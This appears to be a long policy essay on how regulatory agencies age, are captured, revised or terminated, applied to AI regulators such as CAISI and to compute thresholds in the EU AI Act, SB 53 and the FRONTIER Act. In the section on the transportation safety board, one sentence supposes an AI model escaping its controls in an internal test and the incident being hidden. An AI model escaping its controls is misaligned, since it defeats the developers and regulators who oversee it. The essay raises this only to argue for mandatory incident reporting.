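An agency may also have enough procedural freedom but stop using it. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle with four stages. During gestation, reformers campaign for years against some abuse until lawmakers create a commission. In its youth, the commission is aggressive but inexperienced and faces companies with better lawyers. In maturity, the public and Congress lose interest, so the commission avoids conflict, relies on precedent and starts to see itself as the industry's manager. In old age, it is passive and mainly protects the existing order until a scandal or emergency forces change.

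The Interstate Commerce Commission is a good example of ossification. Congress created it in 1887 after farmers and other shippers complained about railway rates. By the middle of the twentieth century it was protecting railways and lorry companies from price competition. Congress abolished it in 1995.

The Federal Trade Commission, founded in 1914, fits much less well. In 1969 separate groups organised by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the American Bar Association described it as badly run and preoccupied with trivial cases. It then recruited new staff and, more than fifty years after its founding, became one of the most ambitious regulators in Washington. In 1978 it proposed restricting television advertising to children. Business groups protested, and in 1980 Congress responded by briefly letting the commission's funding lapse and limiting its powers. Some of what looks like old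 age in an agency may therefore be caution learned from Congress.

Bernstein's cycle depends on public attention fading, which does not happen at a fixed point in an agency's life. An AI regulator might keep the public's attention longer than a railway regulator did, because new models and incidents keep arriving. It could also become passive quickly if a few quiet years followed a burst of alarm.

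Passivity would matter less if agencies that failed to adapt tended to close, but there is little sign of this. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, studied 142 independent US federal agencies and found that those that changed their basic goals, the deepest kind of adaptation, were neither significantly more nor less likely to survive than those that did not. A permanent agency can apparently last for decades without adapting, so lawmakers who want it to keep up with AI have to require that separately.

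### Capture

Bernstein thought industries win regulators over gradually, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that the industry often wants the regulation from the start. As a rule, he wrote, regulation of an industry is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Each company gains a lot from such favours, so it has good reason to organise and support helpful politicians, while the cost to each consumer is too small to be worth fighting.

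Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers used many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries. This is decent evidence that interest groups influenced the limits, but state legislatures set them, so it doesn't show how agencies change with age.

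The Civil Aeronautics Board is harder for Stigler's theory to explain. Its controls kept new competitors off the main air routes, much as the theory would predict, but Congress ended them even though most large airlines opposed the change.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that people diagnose capture too easily. A rule an industry likes may also be good for the public. They want anyone alleging capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

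Carpenter's earlier work on drug approval shows why the standard matters. Large, established companies often get their drugs approved sooner. This could be favouritism, but a regulator that cares only about patients might also approve their drugs sooner, because it has seen more of those companies' work and is less uncertain about it. Approval times alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Regulation is strongly captured when it does the public more harm than good, and lawmakers should then consider abolishing it. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but closing the agency would still leave the public worse off. They think strong capture is rarer than the literature suggests. Some real capture will be impossible to prove by their standard, because companies seldom document their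 intentions for outsiders.

An AI testing office would be vulnerable to capture because it would hire from AI companies, lose staff to them and depend on them for access to unreleased models. These ties justify conflict-of-interest rules, but they don't prove capture. Stronger evidence would be, for example, that the office dropped a useful test after a company lobbied against it, even though the office's engineers wanted to keep it.

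An end date is a weak remedy. If Stigler is right, an industry can shape a regulator in its first year, and each renewal gives companies another chance to bargain over the regulator's powers.

### How long permanent agencies last

All three complaints assume that agencies without an end date actually last. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman took 175 organisations that existed within US executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27 had disappeared by 1973. The political scientist David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite result. He used the government's official manual to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. (His article gives this as 62 percent, but it is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic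 Deaths*.)

| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies studied | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 |
| Share that ended | 15% by 1973 | 59% by the end of 1997 |
| Rough risk of ending in any one year | 0.3% | 3.8% |

The yearly risks are simple averages. Lewis's is 251 endings divided by the combined 6,550 years that the agencies he studied existed. On these averages, an agency in Lewis's study was more than ten times as likely to end in a given year as one in Kaufman's.

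The gap exists partly because Kaufman compared two snapshots fifty years apart. An agency that Congress created in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears in neither, so he missed many short-lived agencies. The organisations he studied also belonged to executive departments and often did work that every government needs, such as collecting taxes. Lewis studied newer agencies, including independent ones, in a period when the government was expanding into new fields.

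Lewis and Kaufman also defined an ending differently. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if some of its staff carried on. Kaufman counted an ending only when the boundary around the group of people had disappeared. Kuipers and colleagues think that Kaufman's selection may have been somewhat conservative and that Lewis's criteria may have overstated agency mortality.

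Lewis's figure better shows how often a new agency keeps its identity, but it overstates how often the government stops doing the work. When Congress ended the Interstate Commerce Commission, it moved the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. The National Biological Service closed in the same period, and most of its staff and functions went to the US Geological Survey. An AI testing office could likewise disappear from the official manual while its engineers kept running the same tests for another agency.

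Lewis also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. The risk of termination rose by about 67 percent when the president belonged to a different party from the president under whom the agency was created, and it roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and the House of Representatives. He estimated that agencies designed to be temporary faced nearly four times the risk of others. War also raised the risk, because presidents reorganised the government to fight it.

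An agency can also make enemies with unwelcome findings. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and a survey that touched on race in Mississippi, and President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary later closed it. An office that publishes alarming test results about a popular AI product could run a similar risk.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, repeated the exercise with 63 bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. About half lasted no more than 12 years, but 16 still existed in 2007. The 25 that Congress created by law had lasted an average of 37 years, compared with 23 for the rest. Eight based on an executive or departmental order averaged less than nine years.

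The eleven bodies with sunset clauses lasted about 22 years on average, compared with 30 for those without. These are raw averages for small groups that did very different work, so the clause may explain little of the gap. Party change mattered less than Lewis's results suggest, since 83 percent of the closures happened while Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House. Many of the closed bodies had dealt with the Depression and were no longer needed.

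The broader evidence also counts against the idea that agencies last forever. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations of all kinds close, expecting private companies to have the highest rates, but found the highest average rates in the US federal government. An agency's permanent legal status when it opens is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

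Lawmakers can also use abolition to reform a permanent agency. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the commission two conflicting jobs, promoting the new industry and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s outside scientists and some of the commission's own experts doubted its assurances about emergency cooling, which is meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. Critics argued that an agency with a stake in the industry's growth could not judge such questions fairly.

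The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and divided its work. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while research and weapons work went to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. By Lewis's definition this was a termination, although licences and safety rules stayed in force and reactors were never without a regulator.

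The split removed the conflict from the law, but many of the staff moved to the new regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the regulator. More recently, critics have said the regulator is too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Congress made both changes without a sunset clause, although the split came twenty years after the law that had created the conflict.

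### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

Until 2026 Congress could give an agency a permanent statute and also give its leaders some protection from removal by the president. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, for instance, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. She sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the same protection.

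On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three against her and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution never mentions such a removal power and that the founders disagreed about it.

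The ruling covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but dozens of agencies have similar protections that probably no longer hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court treated three activities as executive: issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them inside the agency, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. An AI regulator that could fine a company or block a model's release would almost certainly be exercising executive power. An office that only published research might not be, though the Court did not say exactly where executive power ends.

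The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that the administration had probably broken the statute by not letting her respond before it fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

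Bodies that work for Congress may also be exempt. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court left this possibility open. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. A revived technology assessment office inside Congress could therefore probably have leaders the president cannot dismiss, but it could not regulate companies.

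A founding statute still gives an agency considerable protection. The president can replace the agency's leaders but cannot repeal its powers or duties. Congress can require Senate approval of new leaders, and a quorum or a supermajority vote for decisions. It can also prescribe how the agency reaches decisions. The slow procedures that McGarity criticised help protect existing rules, because a new chair who wants to cancel one normally has to go through notice and comment again and defend the change in court.

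These safeguards have limits. Vacancies can stop a board from acting, and a president who dislikes its work can now create them by dismissing members and not nominating replacements. Requiring bipartisan support for decisions gives little protection if the president has removed every member from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may also slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

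The ruling also weakens one argument for permanence. Gibson Dunn expects agency policy to swing more from one president to the next. A company that dislikes an AI regulator's decisions can now wait for an election, even if it can't wait for the regulator to close. The record of how long agencies survive may also need revising. According to Boin and colleagues, Lewis found in later work that agencies lasted longer if their leaders had fixed terms and the law limited how many could come from one party. Fixed terms probably help less without protection from removal.

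### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, and its members came from government and industry. It had no founding statute, and its leaders had no protection from removal. The executive order let the secretary of homeland security decide every two years whether to extend the board, and the board could not force companies to hand over evidence.

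The board still produced useful work. In 2024 it reported on how Chinese hackers had read senior US officials' emails through Microsoft's online service. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and had an inadequate security culture.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated several American telephone companies. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first. It did not have to evaluate the board's work first or ask Congress for a vote.

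In 2023 the department had asked Congress to put the board into law and give it the power to demand evidence, but Congress had not done so. A statute might not have saved the individual members, especially after *Slaughter*. But it could have required the department to replace them, preserved the board's access to evidence and set a date for the Salt Typhoon report. Without a statute, the new administration could stop the investigation within a day.

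## Bodies required to revise their own rules

Lawmakers sometimes write a duty to adapt into a permanent agency's founding law, because such an agency can survive for decades without adapting. A self-revising body stays open while only its rules are in question, unlike an agency under sunset review, where lawmakers decide whether it should continue to exist.

### What a duty to revise needs

A duty to revise has four parts: a source of new evidence, a date or event that starts the review, legal power to change the rule, and an outside check on whether the review took place and was done honestly. Agencies have gone without each of these parts, with poor results.

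For many years the Food and Drug Administration depended on doctors to report the side effects of drugs already on sale. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) explain in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that reports were patchy because a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment, and find time to file one. The agency could act against a dangerous drug but often lacked the evidence to do so. In 2004 the painkiller Vioxx left the market after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 Congress let the agency order companies to run further studies of drugs on sale.

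A board of scientists at the National Academies used to review the US recommended daily allowances for vitamins and minerals about every five years. After the National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995, reviews no longer had a dependable date, because each could start only when enough sponsors agreed to pay for it. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies, two of them Canadian.

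The Delaney Clause, the 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, left regulators unable to act on good evidence. An outside check is the easiest part of a review requirement to leave out, because a promise to review looks the same on paper without one. McCray and colleagues found six policy statements in which agencies had promised to review their rules every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that any of them had led to a review. Outsiders can often enforce a statutory deadline in court, but they usually can't enforce an agency's own policy statement.

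### A survey of 32 initiatives

McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often US regulators update old rules when knowledge improves. They used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which the agency had committed in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch, and somebody made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the re-evaluation.

A 1996 report to the American Bar Association covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only eleven usable examples. Lawyers and officials supplied twelve more when asked. Nine government-wide initiatives, such as presidential orders to review old rules, brought the total to 32.

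To pass the first screening, an initiative had to have actually happened and to have involved substantive changes to existing rules. More than half failed. In a few of the rest, agencies altered or dropped rules without studying their effects. In others, agencies studied the effects but did not change the rules. The federal road safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust the rule.

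The five remaining programmes covered air-quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In the three regulatory programmes, the agency itself had not pushed for the arrangement. Congress designed the air-quality reviews, for example. All five programmes separated those who assessed the evidence from those who decided what to do about it.

The 32 initiatives came from a search for agencies that reviewed their rules, so the share of all federal programmes that practise planned adaptation is probably lower than five in 32. McCray and colleagues describe the older drug programme as a weak form of planned adaptation, and the nutrition boards issue recommendations that other agencies put into effect. The survey shows that planned adaptation can exist in contentious fields, but it does not measure whether the five programmes ended up with better rules than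 they would have had anyway.

Interest in the idea has since spread beyond those fields. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that applied it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. (IRGC is the International Risk Governance Council.)

### Air-quality standards

The EPA sets national limits for six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress required it to review each limit every five years, a detail that negotiators from the two chambers added at the last minute.

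The agency's research staff begin a review by summarising everything known about a pollutant's effects on health. Outside specialists check the summary under the supervision of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which is separate from the office that runs the air programme. Policy officials then consider whether the limit should change, and the head of the agency decides.

Tiny airborne particles are by far the most important of the six pollutants. McCray and colleagues cite estimates from the 2000s that clean air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation, and that 90 percent of that share came from controlling particles. These figures imply that controlling particles produced about two-thirds of the total, although the estimates are very uncertain.

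| Year | Decision on particles |
|---|---|
| 1971 | First limit, covering airborne particles of nearly all sizes |
| 1987 | Limit now covers only particles under 10 micrometres across |
| 1997 | New limits for particles under 2.5 micrometres, including a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre |
| 2006 | Stricter daily limit for the smallest particles |
| 2012 | Yearly average cut to 12 |
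| 2020 | No change |
| 2024 | Yearly average cut to 9 |

The early policy targeted visible black smoke. Later research showed that smaller particles did more harm, so the agency changed what it measured as well as how much it allowed. The reviews prompted some of that research. Congress gave the agency more money for particle research than it had requested, and the National Academies planned a ten-year programme around the questions the next reviews would have to cover. McCray and colleagues see this as a major advantage of planned adaptation. If everyone regards a rule as settled, nobody has much reason to pay for studies of it.

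The agency has often missed its five-year deadline. Ten years passed between the first two revisions in the table and nine before the next. The American Lung Association had to sue to obtain the 1997 decision, and other reviews also began only after lawsuits. The 2024 decision came within five years of the previous one, but only because a new administration had reopened the 2020 decision. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be shorter than the science requires. Even so, the deadline was useful when the agency missed it, because it gave outsiders grounds to sue.

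A lawsuit can force an overdue review to start, but it is less effective at protecting the quality of the science. In 2018 the EPA disbanded the panel of particle pollution specialists that had been helping its advisory committee. The next year, the committee told the agency it needed that expertise back. The specialists met again on their own and recommended a stricter limit, but the agency left the limit unchanged in 2020. In January 2025 a new administration dismissed every member of the advisory committee. That November the EPA asked a federal court to strike down its own 2024 limit, arguing that it had skipped part of the full review the law requires.

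### The National Transportation Safety Board

In aviation safety, reviews follow accidents rather than a five-year cycle, and a body separate from the regulator carries them out. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams of investigators ready to travel at short notice, determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes. The board cannot make rules, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, decides whether to adopt its recommendations.

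Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Department of Transportation, under a law that took effect in 1975, after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed to follow through on one of the board's recommendations. In 1972, a cargo door blew open on a DC-10 in flight. The crew landed safely, and the board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA accepted a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the repairs. In 1974, the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. FAA staff may still help with an investigation, but they cannot take part when the board decides the cause.

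The secretary of transportation must answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. McCray and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service count of well over 10,000 recommendations, of which the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80 percent. That figure probably overstates the system's success, because it gives a minor change to a manual the same weight as the redesign of an aircraft. The temporary commission on human experiments had a similar right to a reply, and its proposals also fared well.

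Costly recommendations can take much longer. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the board urged the FAA within months to reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue the rule until 2008. In March 2025, the FAA restricted helicopter flights near Washington's Reagan National Airport within days of an urgent recommendation, but that change was cheap and followed a collision that had killed 67 people six weeks earlier. The board's investigators had found more than 15,000 occasions since 2021 on which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport. The FAA already held the data but had nobody whose job was to look for the pattern.

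The board depends on accidents that are hard to hide. Plane crashes leave wreckage, and airlines must report them. If an AI model escaped its controls in an internal test, the company could keep the incident secret unless a law required a report.

### Retrospective review across the government

Presidents of both parties have told every agency to re-examine its old rules. Jimmy Carter did so in 1978 and Ronald Reagan in 1981. In 1992 George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to find rules that were unnecessary or burdensome, and Bill Clinton later set up a programme of periodic reviews. Only the Bush effort left a public account of its results. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on it, found it hard to identify specific changes it had produced. The White House budget office then asked the public for help and in 2002 reported that people had named 71 rules. It required agencies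 to defend 23 of them in writing. By 2004 the office seemed to have dropped the exercise.

Two GAO reports give better numbers, though they appear to conflict. The first, *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), covered nine agencies that reported completing more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. It found that reviews required by statute most often led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to further action more often. Writers often cite the total as proof that reviews change little, which is a broader claim than GAO made. The total also counts reviews rather than rules, and a single review can cover several rules.

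In 2014 GAO published a second report under the same main title. It examined 22 agencies that were reviewing their rules under orders from President Obama. The agencies had completed 246 analyses by August 2013, and more than 90 percent of these led them to revise, clarify or remove some text.

The higher rate probably reflects how the rules were chosen rather than a much greater willingness to change. Obama's order asked agencies to look for rules that might be outmoded, ineffective, insufficient or excessively burdensome, so they chose rules they already wanted to change. The statutory reviews had covered rules because of their age or their effect on small businesses, whether or not anyone thought they were faulty. A low rate of change among those rules may mean that many still worked, or that staff treated the reviews as a formality. Neither rate shows whether the public was better off,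 and the 90 percent includes changes as small as clarifying a sentence.

### The health department's expiry rule

In January 2021, on the last full day of President Trump's first term, the US Department of Health and Human Services published a rule meant to force it to review its own regulations. The rule required the department to assess most of its regulations every ten years and to review in more depth those that significantly affected small businesses. Any regulation the department failed to assess on time would expire. For older regulations, the deadline was five years after the rule took effect.

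The department argued, fairly, that it had neglected its duty under a 1980 law to review rules affecting small businesses. But it had roughly 18,000 regulations, many of them old enough to fall due for review within the first five years. They covered areas such as food safety, hospital standards and eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Santa Clara County in California and several health groups sued in March 2021, before the rule took effect. They objected that a regulation could expire just because nobody had assessed it in time. The new administration postponed the rule, then withdrew it in May 2022 after concluding that the original estimate of the work was far too low and that automatic expiry would have caused confusion and harm.

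The expiry rule never took effect, so it is unknown whether the threat of expiry would have worked. Its design had an obvious flaw, because an official could have removed a regulation by assigning too few staff to review it, rather than going through the usual notice and comment. In April 2025 President Trump revived the idea for energy regulations, ordering several agencies to attach expiry dates that they could extend after asking for public comment.

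A missed review has a milder consequence under the air-quality law. The old limit stays in force, and outsiders can ask a court to order the review. That is slow, but people keep the existing protection while they wait.

### Revision clauses in AI law

Several AI laws and bills cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is easier to measure than danger, and a company can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the laws provide for later changes.

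| | EU AI Act (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who reviews it | European Commission | California Department of Technology | An under secretary of commerce |
| How often | Whenever technology requires | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | At least every two years |
| Who can change it | The Commission, subject to veto | The state legislature | The under secretary |
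| Direction | Up or down | Up or down | Up only |

EU law presumes that general-purpose models above its threshold carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing and incident reports. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It can also designate individual models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not carry systemic risk. The act as adopted also requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

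SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Every year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, including the threshold. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself. This would be a serious weakness in Congress, where inaction is normal, but it matters less in California, where the legislature sends the governor around a thousand bills a year.

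The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would regulate the most capable AI models. Each year, the under secretary would have to review the minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. The private organisations that check the largest developers would need a plan for keeping their methods up to date, and could lose their licences if new technology made those methods obsolete.

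The under secretary could tighten or loosen the standards for safety frameworks but could only raise the computation threshold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an outside analysis of the bill, points out this limit. These details come from the July text, which Trahan has since revised, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### When training becomes four times as efficient

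Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold in the July bill. The bill would require the company to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before releasing it. Researchers then find ways to train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computation. The new model needs 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, so the bill would not cover it. To offset the efficiency gain, the under secretary would have to cut the threshold to a quarter of its old value, 2.5 × 10^25, but the bill would allow only an increase.

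A company that has already trained a model larger than the second one is still a "frontier developer", but it doesn't have to report on the second model. The law doesn't cover a newcomer that has trained nothing larger.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a fourfold gain in training efficiency would take 16 months. The July bill allows two years between reviews and requires at least 180 days' notice before a new threshold takes effect. Over those 30 months, efficiency would improve about thirteenfold. The estimate has a wide margin of error and covers an earlier period, so it is only a rough guide to the next few years.

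There is also a case for raising the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations with models that have become ordinary, so a law meant to cover only the leading developers would have to raise its threshold to exclude them. The July bill instead requires the under secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become harmless because a rival has built a better one, although defences may have improved in the meantime. The bill's criterion could therefore require a lower threshold, even though the bill doesn't allow the under secretary to lower it.

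The gap is narrower than it looks, because leading companies tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models and would mostly stay above the threshold. Most models that fell below it would match what the leaders had released a year or two earlier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the heavier duties, such as yearly audits, apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a small developer, a lower threshold would mainly add duties to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents.

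Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, creates another gap. The bill adds the computation a developer uses to modify an earlier model to that of the original training run, but it does not mention distillation. A distilled model could gain much of an expensive model's ability while its own training stayed well below 10^26 operations.

### Who should be able to move the line

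A power to change a threshold lets officials decide which companies a law covers, and many people think only elected lawmakers should do that. Businesses made this argument against the EPA's 1997 air-quality limits. An appeals court agreed that the agency was using the Clean Air Act to exercise legislative power, but in 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Congress had given the agency enough guidance by telling it to set the limits needed to protect public health. A power to adjust an AI threshold by a stated criterion would probably pass the same test. Spelling out the power would also be safer, because the Court has recently become less willing to find important powers in vague language.

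The EU gives elected bodies more control. The Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, of any change to the threshold, and either can block it within three months. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Unlike with an ordinary sunset clause, the power does not lapse if an overloaded legislature fails to act.

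Some critics worry that an agency allowed to revise its own rules will keep enlarging its mission. The transportation board's mission has grown from investigating disasters to also studying near misses and publishing a list of its most wanted safety improvements, which has covered, for example, the danger of car airbags to children. This has done little harm, since the board can only recommend. A regulator with the power to fine companies needs firmer limits. The EU lets the Commission add uses of AI within eight high-risk areas, such as education and employment, but only new legislation can add a ninth area.

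The one-way threshold in the July bill is probably a protection of this kind, because it assures companies that only Congress can extend the law to them. But it also ties the law to the training methods of 2026, which is a large drawback. Congress could instead let the under secretary lower the threshold as far as a fixed minimum, say 10^25 operations, or give lawmakers a few months to veto a reduction. Either would let the law adapt to new training methods while still limiting the growth of the agency's mission.

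McCray and colleagues take the objection about instability most seriously. They ask whether it is fair to make a company obey a rule that the agency might soon soften or remove. An agency that keeps changing its rules can also look weak or politically driven. Some officials told them that they could not afford to re-examine old rules because the budget for writing new ones was already stretched. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one that upsets their plans, and that public-interest groups may fear losing a second fight against better-funded opponents. They did not test these conjectures about why planned adaptation is rare.

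The particle limits were fairly stable at first, with four revisions in the 41 years to 2012. The sharper swings since 2020 have followed changes of president, and they may become more common now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it easier for presidents to replace the leaders of regulatory agencies. A duty to revise gives new leaders a lawful opportunity to reopen rules they dislike. They would find it harder to change those rules on political grounds alone if they had to identify the new evidence that justifies the change and respond publicly to an independent scientific panel. The panel's members would need some protection too, since the EPA was able to dismiss its whole advisory committee at once.

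## How long existing and proposed AI bodies are meant to last

Most AI bodies that governments have set up since 2023 have no end date. Several have no founding statute either, so an official can close or redirect them without lawmakers' approval. The table compares them with three arrangements proposed in US bills.

| Body | Legal basis | End date | Who must act for it to continue | Result of inaction |
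|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | Decision of the US Commerce Department | None | Nobody, apart from the lawmakers who vote its budget | It continues |
| CAISI under the June 2026 draft | Federal statute | Three years after enactment | Congress | It loses its statute, duties and fees |
| Under secretary for AI security, July 2026 bill | Federal statute | None | Nobody, apart from the lawmakers who vote the budget | The post continues, but each emergency order lapses |
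| Evaluation programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Federal statute | Seven years after enactment | Congress | The programme ends |
| Super Intelligence Force | Decision of the US president | None in statute | Nobody, as long as the president wants it | It continues |
| Utah's Office of AI Policy | State statute | 1 July 2027 | The state legislature | The state repeals its founding law |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision, with duties in the AI Act | None | Nobody | It continues |
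| UK AI Security Institute | Decision of ministers | None | Nobody, apart from those who set its budget | It continues |
| South Korea's national AI committee | National statute | Five years after the law took effect | The National Assembly | The committee closes |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution | None, but members serve three years | The General Assembly, which appoints members | The panel has no members |

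### CAISI without a statute

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, without a founding law from Congress. The institute had no power to demand access to AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their new models before release.

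In September 2024, the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would have established the institute in law and renamed it. The next month, more than sixty companies, universities and advocacy groups urged Congress to pass such a law before the end of the year, but Congress did not pass one in time.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because its authority came from the Commerce Department's general powers. Its director left in February, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and guard against foreign rules that burden American companies. CAISI continued testing models,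 and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

By Lewis's definition, this was not a termination. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which also had no statutory basis, did not survive under the same administration. Nothing in the law explains the difference. It arose possibly because AI companies wanted a single government office to deal with, while the review board had few comparable allies.

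CAISI's role has grown since then. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects CAISI to be central to that testing.

But the government can restrict a model without CAISI. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that an export control directive had suspended the use of two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not easily separate those users from the rest, so it suspended access for all customers. Cato says the directive resulted from an informal evaluation with unclear standards, and that the government had never used export controls this way before. If a law on AI oversight expired,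 officials could still use broad powers such as these.

### What would expire under the June draft

A week earlier, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of a U.S. House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would establish CAISI in law and list 27 duties for it, from evaluating foreign models to licensing the private organisations that audit AI companies. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also charge fees to the auditors and to large AI developers, and spend the money without an appropriation. The Office of Technology Assessment had no such fee income when Congress withdrew its funding.

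The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, mentions a three-year sunset only for the override of state laws on AI development. Cato's analysis says the sunset also covers all the CAISI provisions. The bill text supports Cato's reading. The section founding CAISI ends with a clause under which it "shall terminate" three years after enactment. Separate clauses put the same limit on the reporting rules for developers, the audits and the override of state laws.

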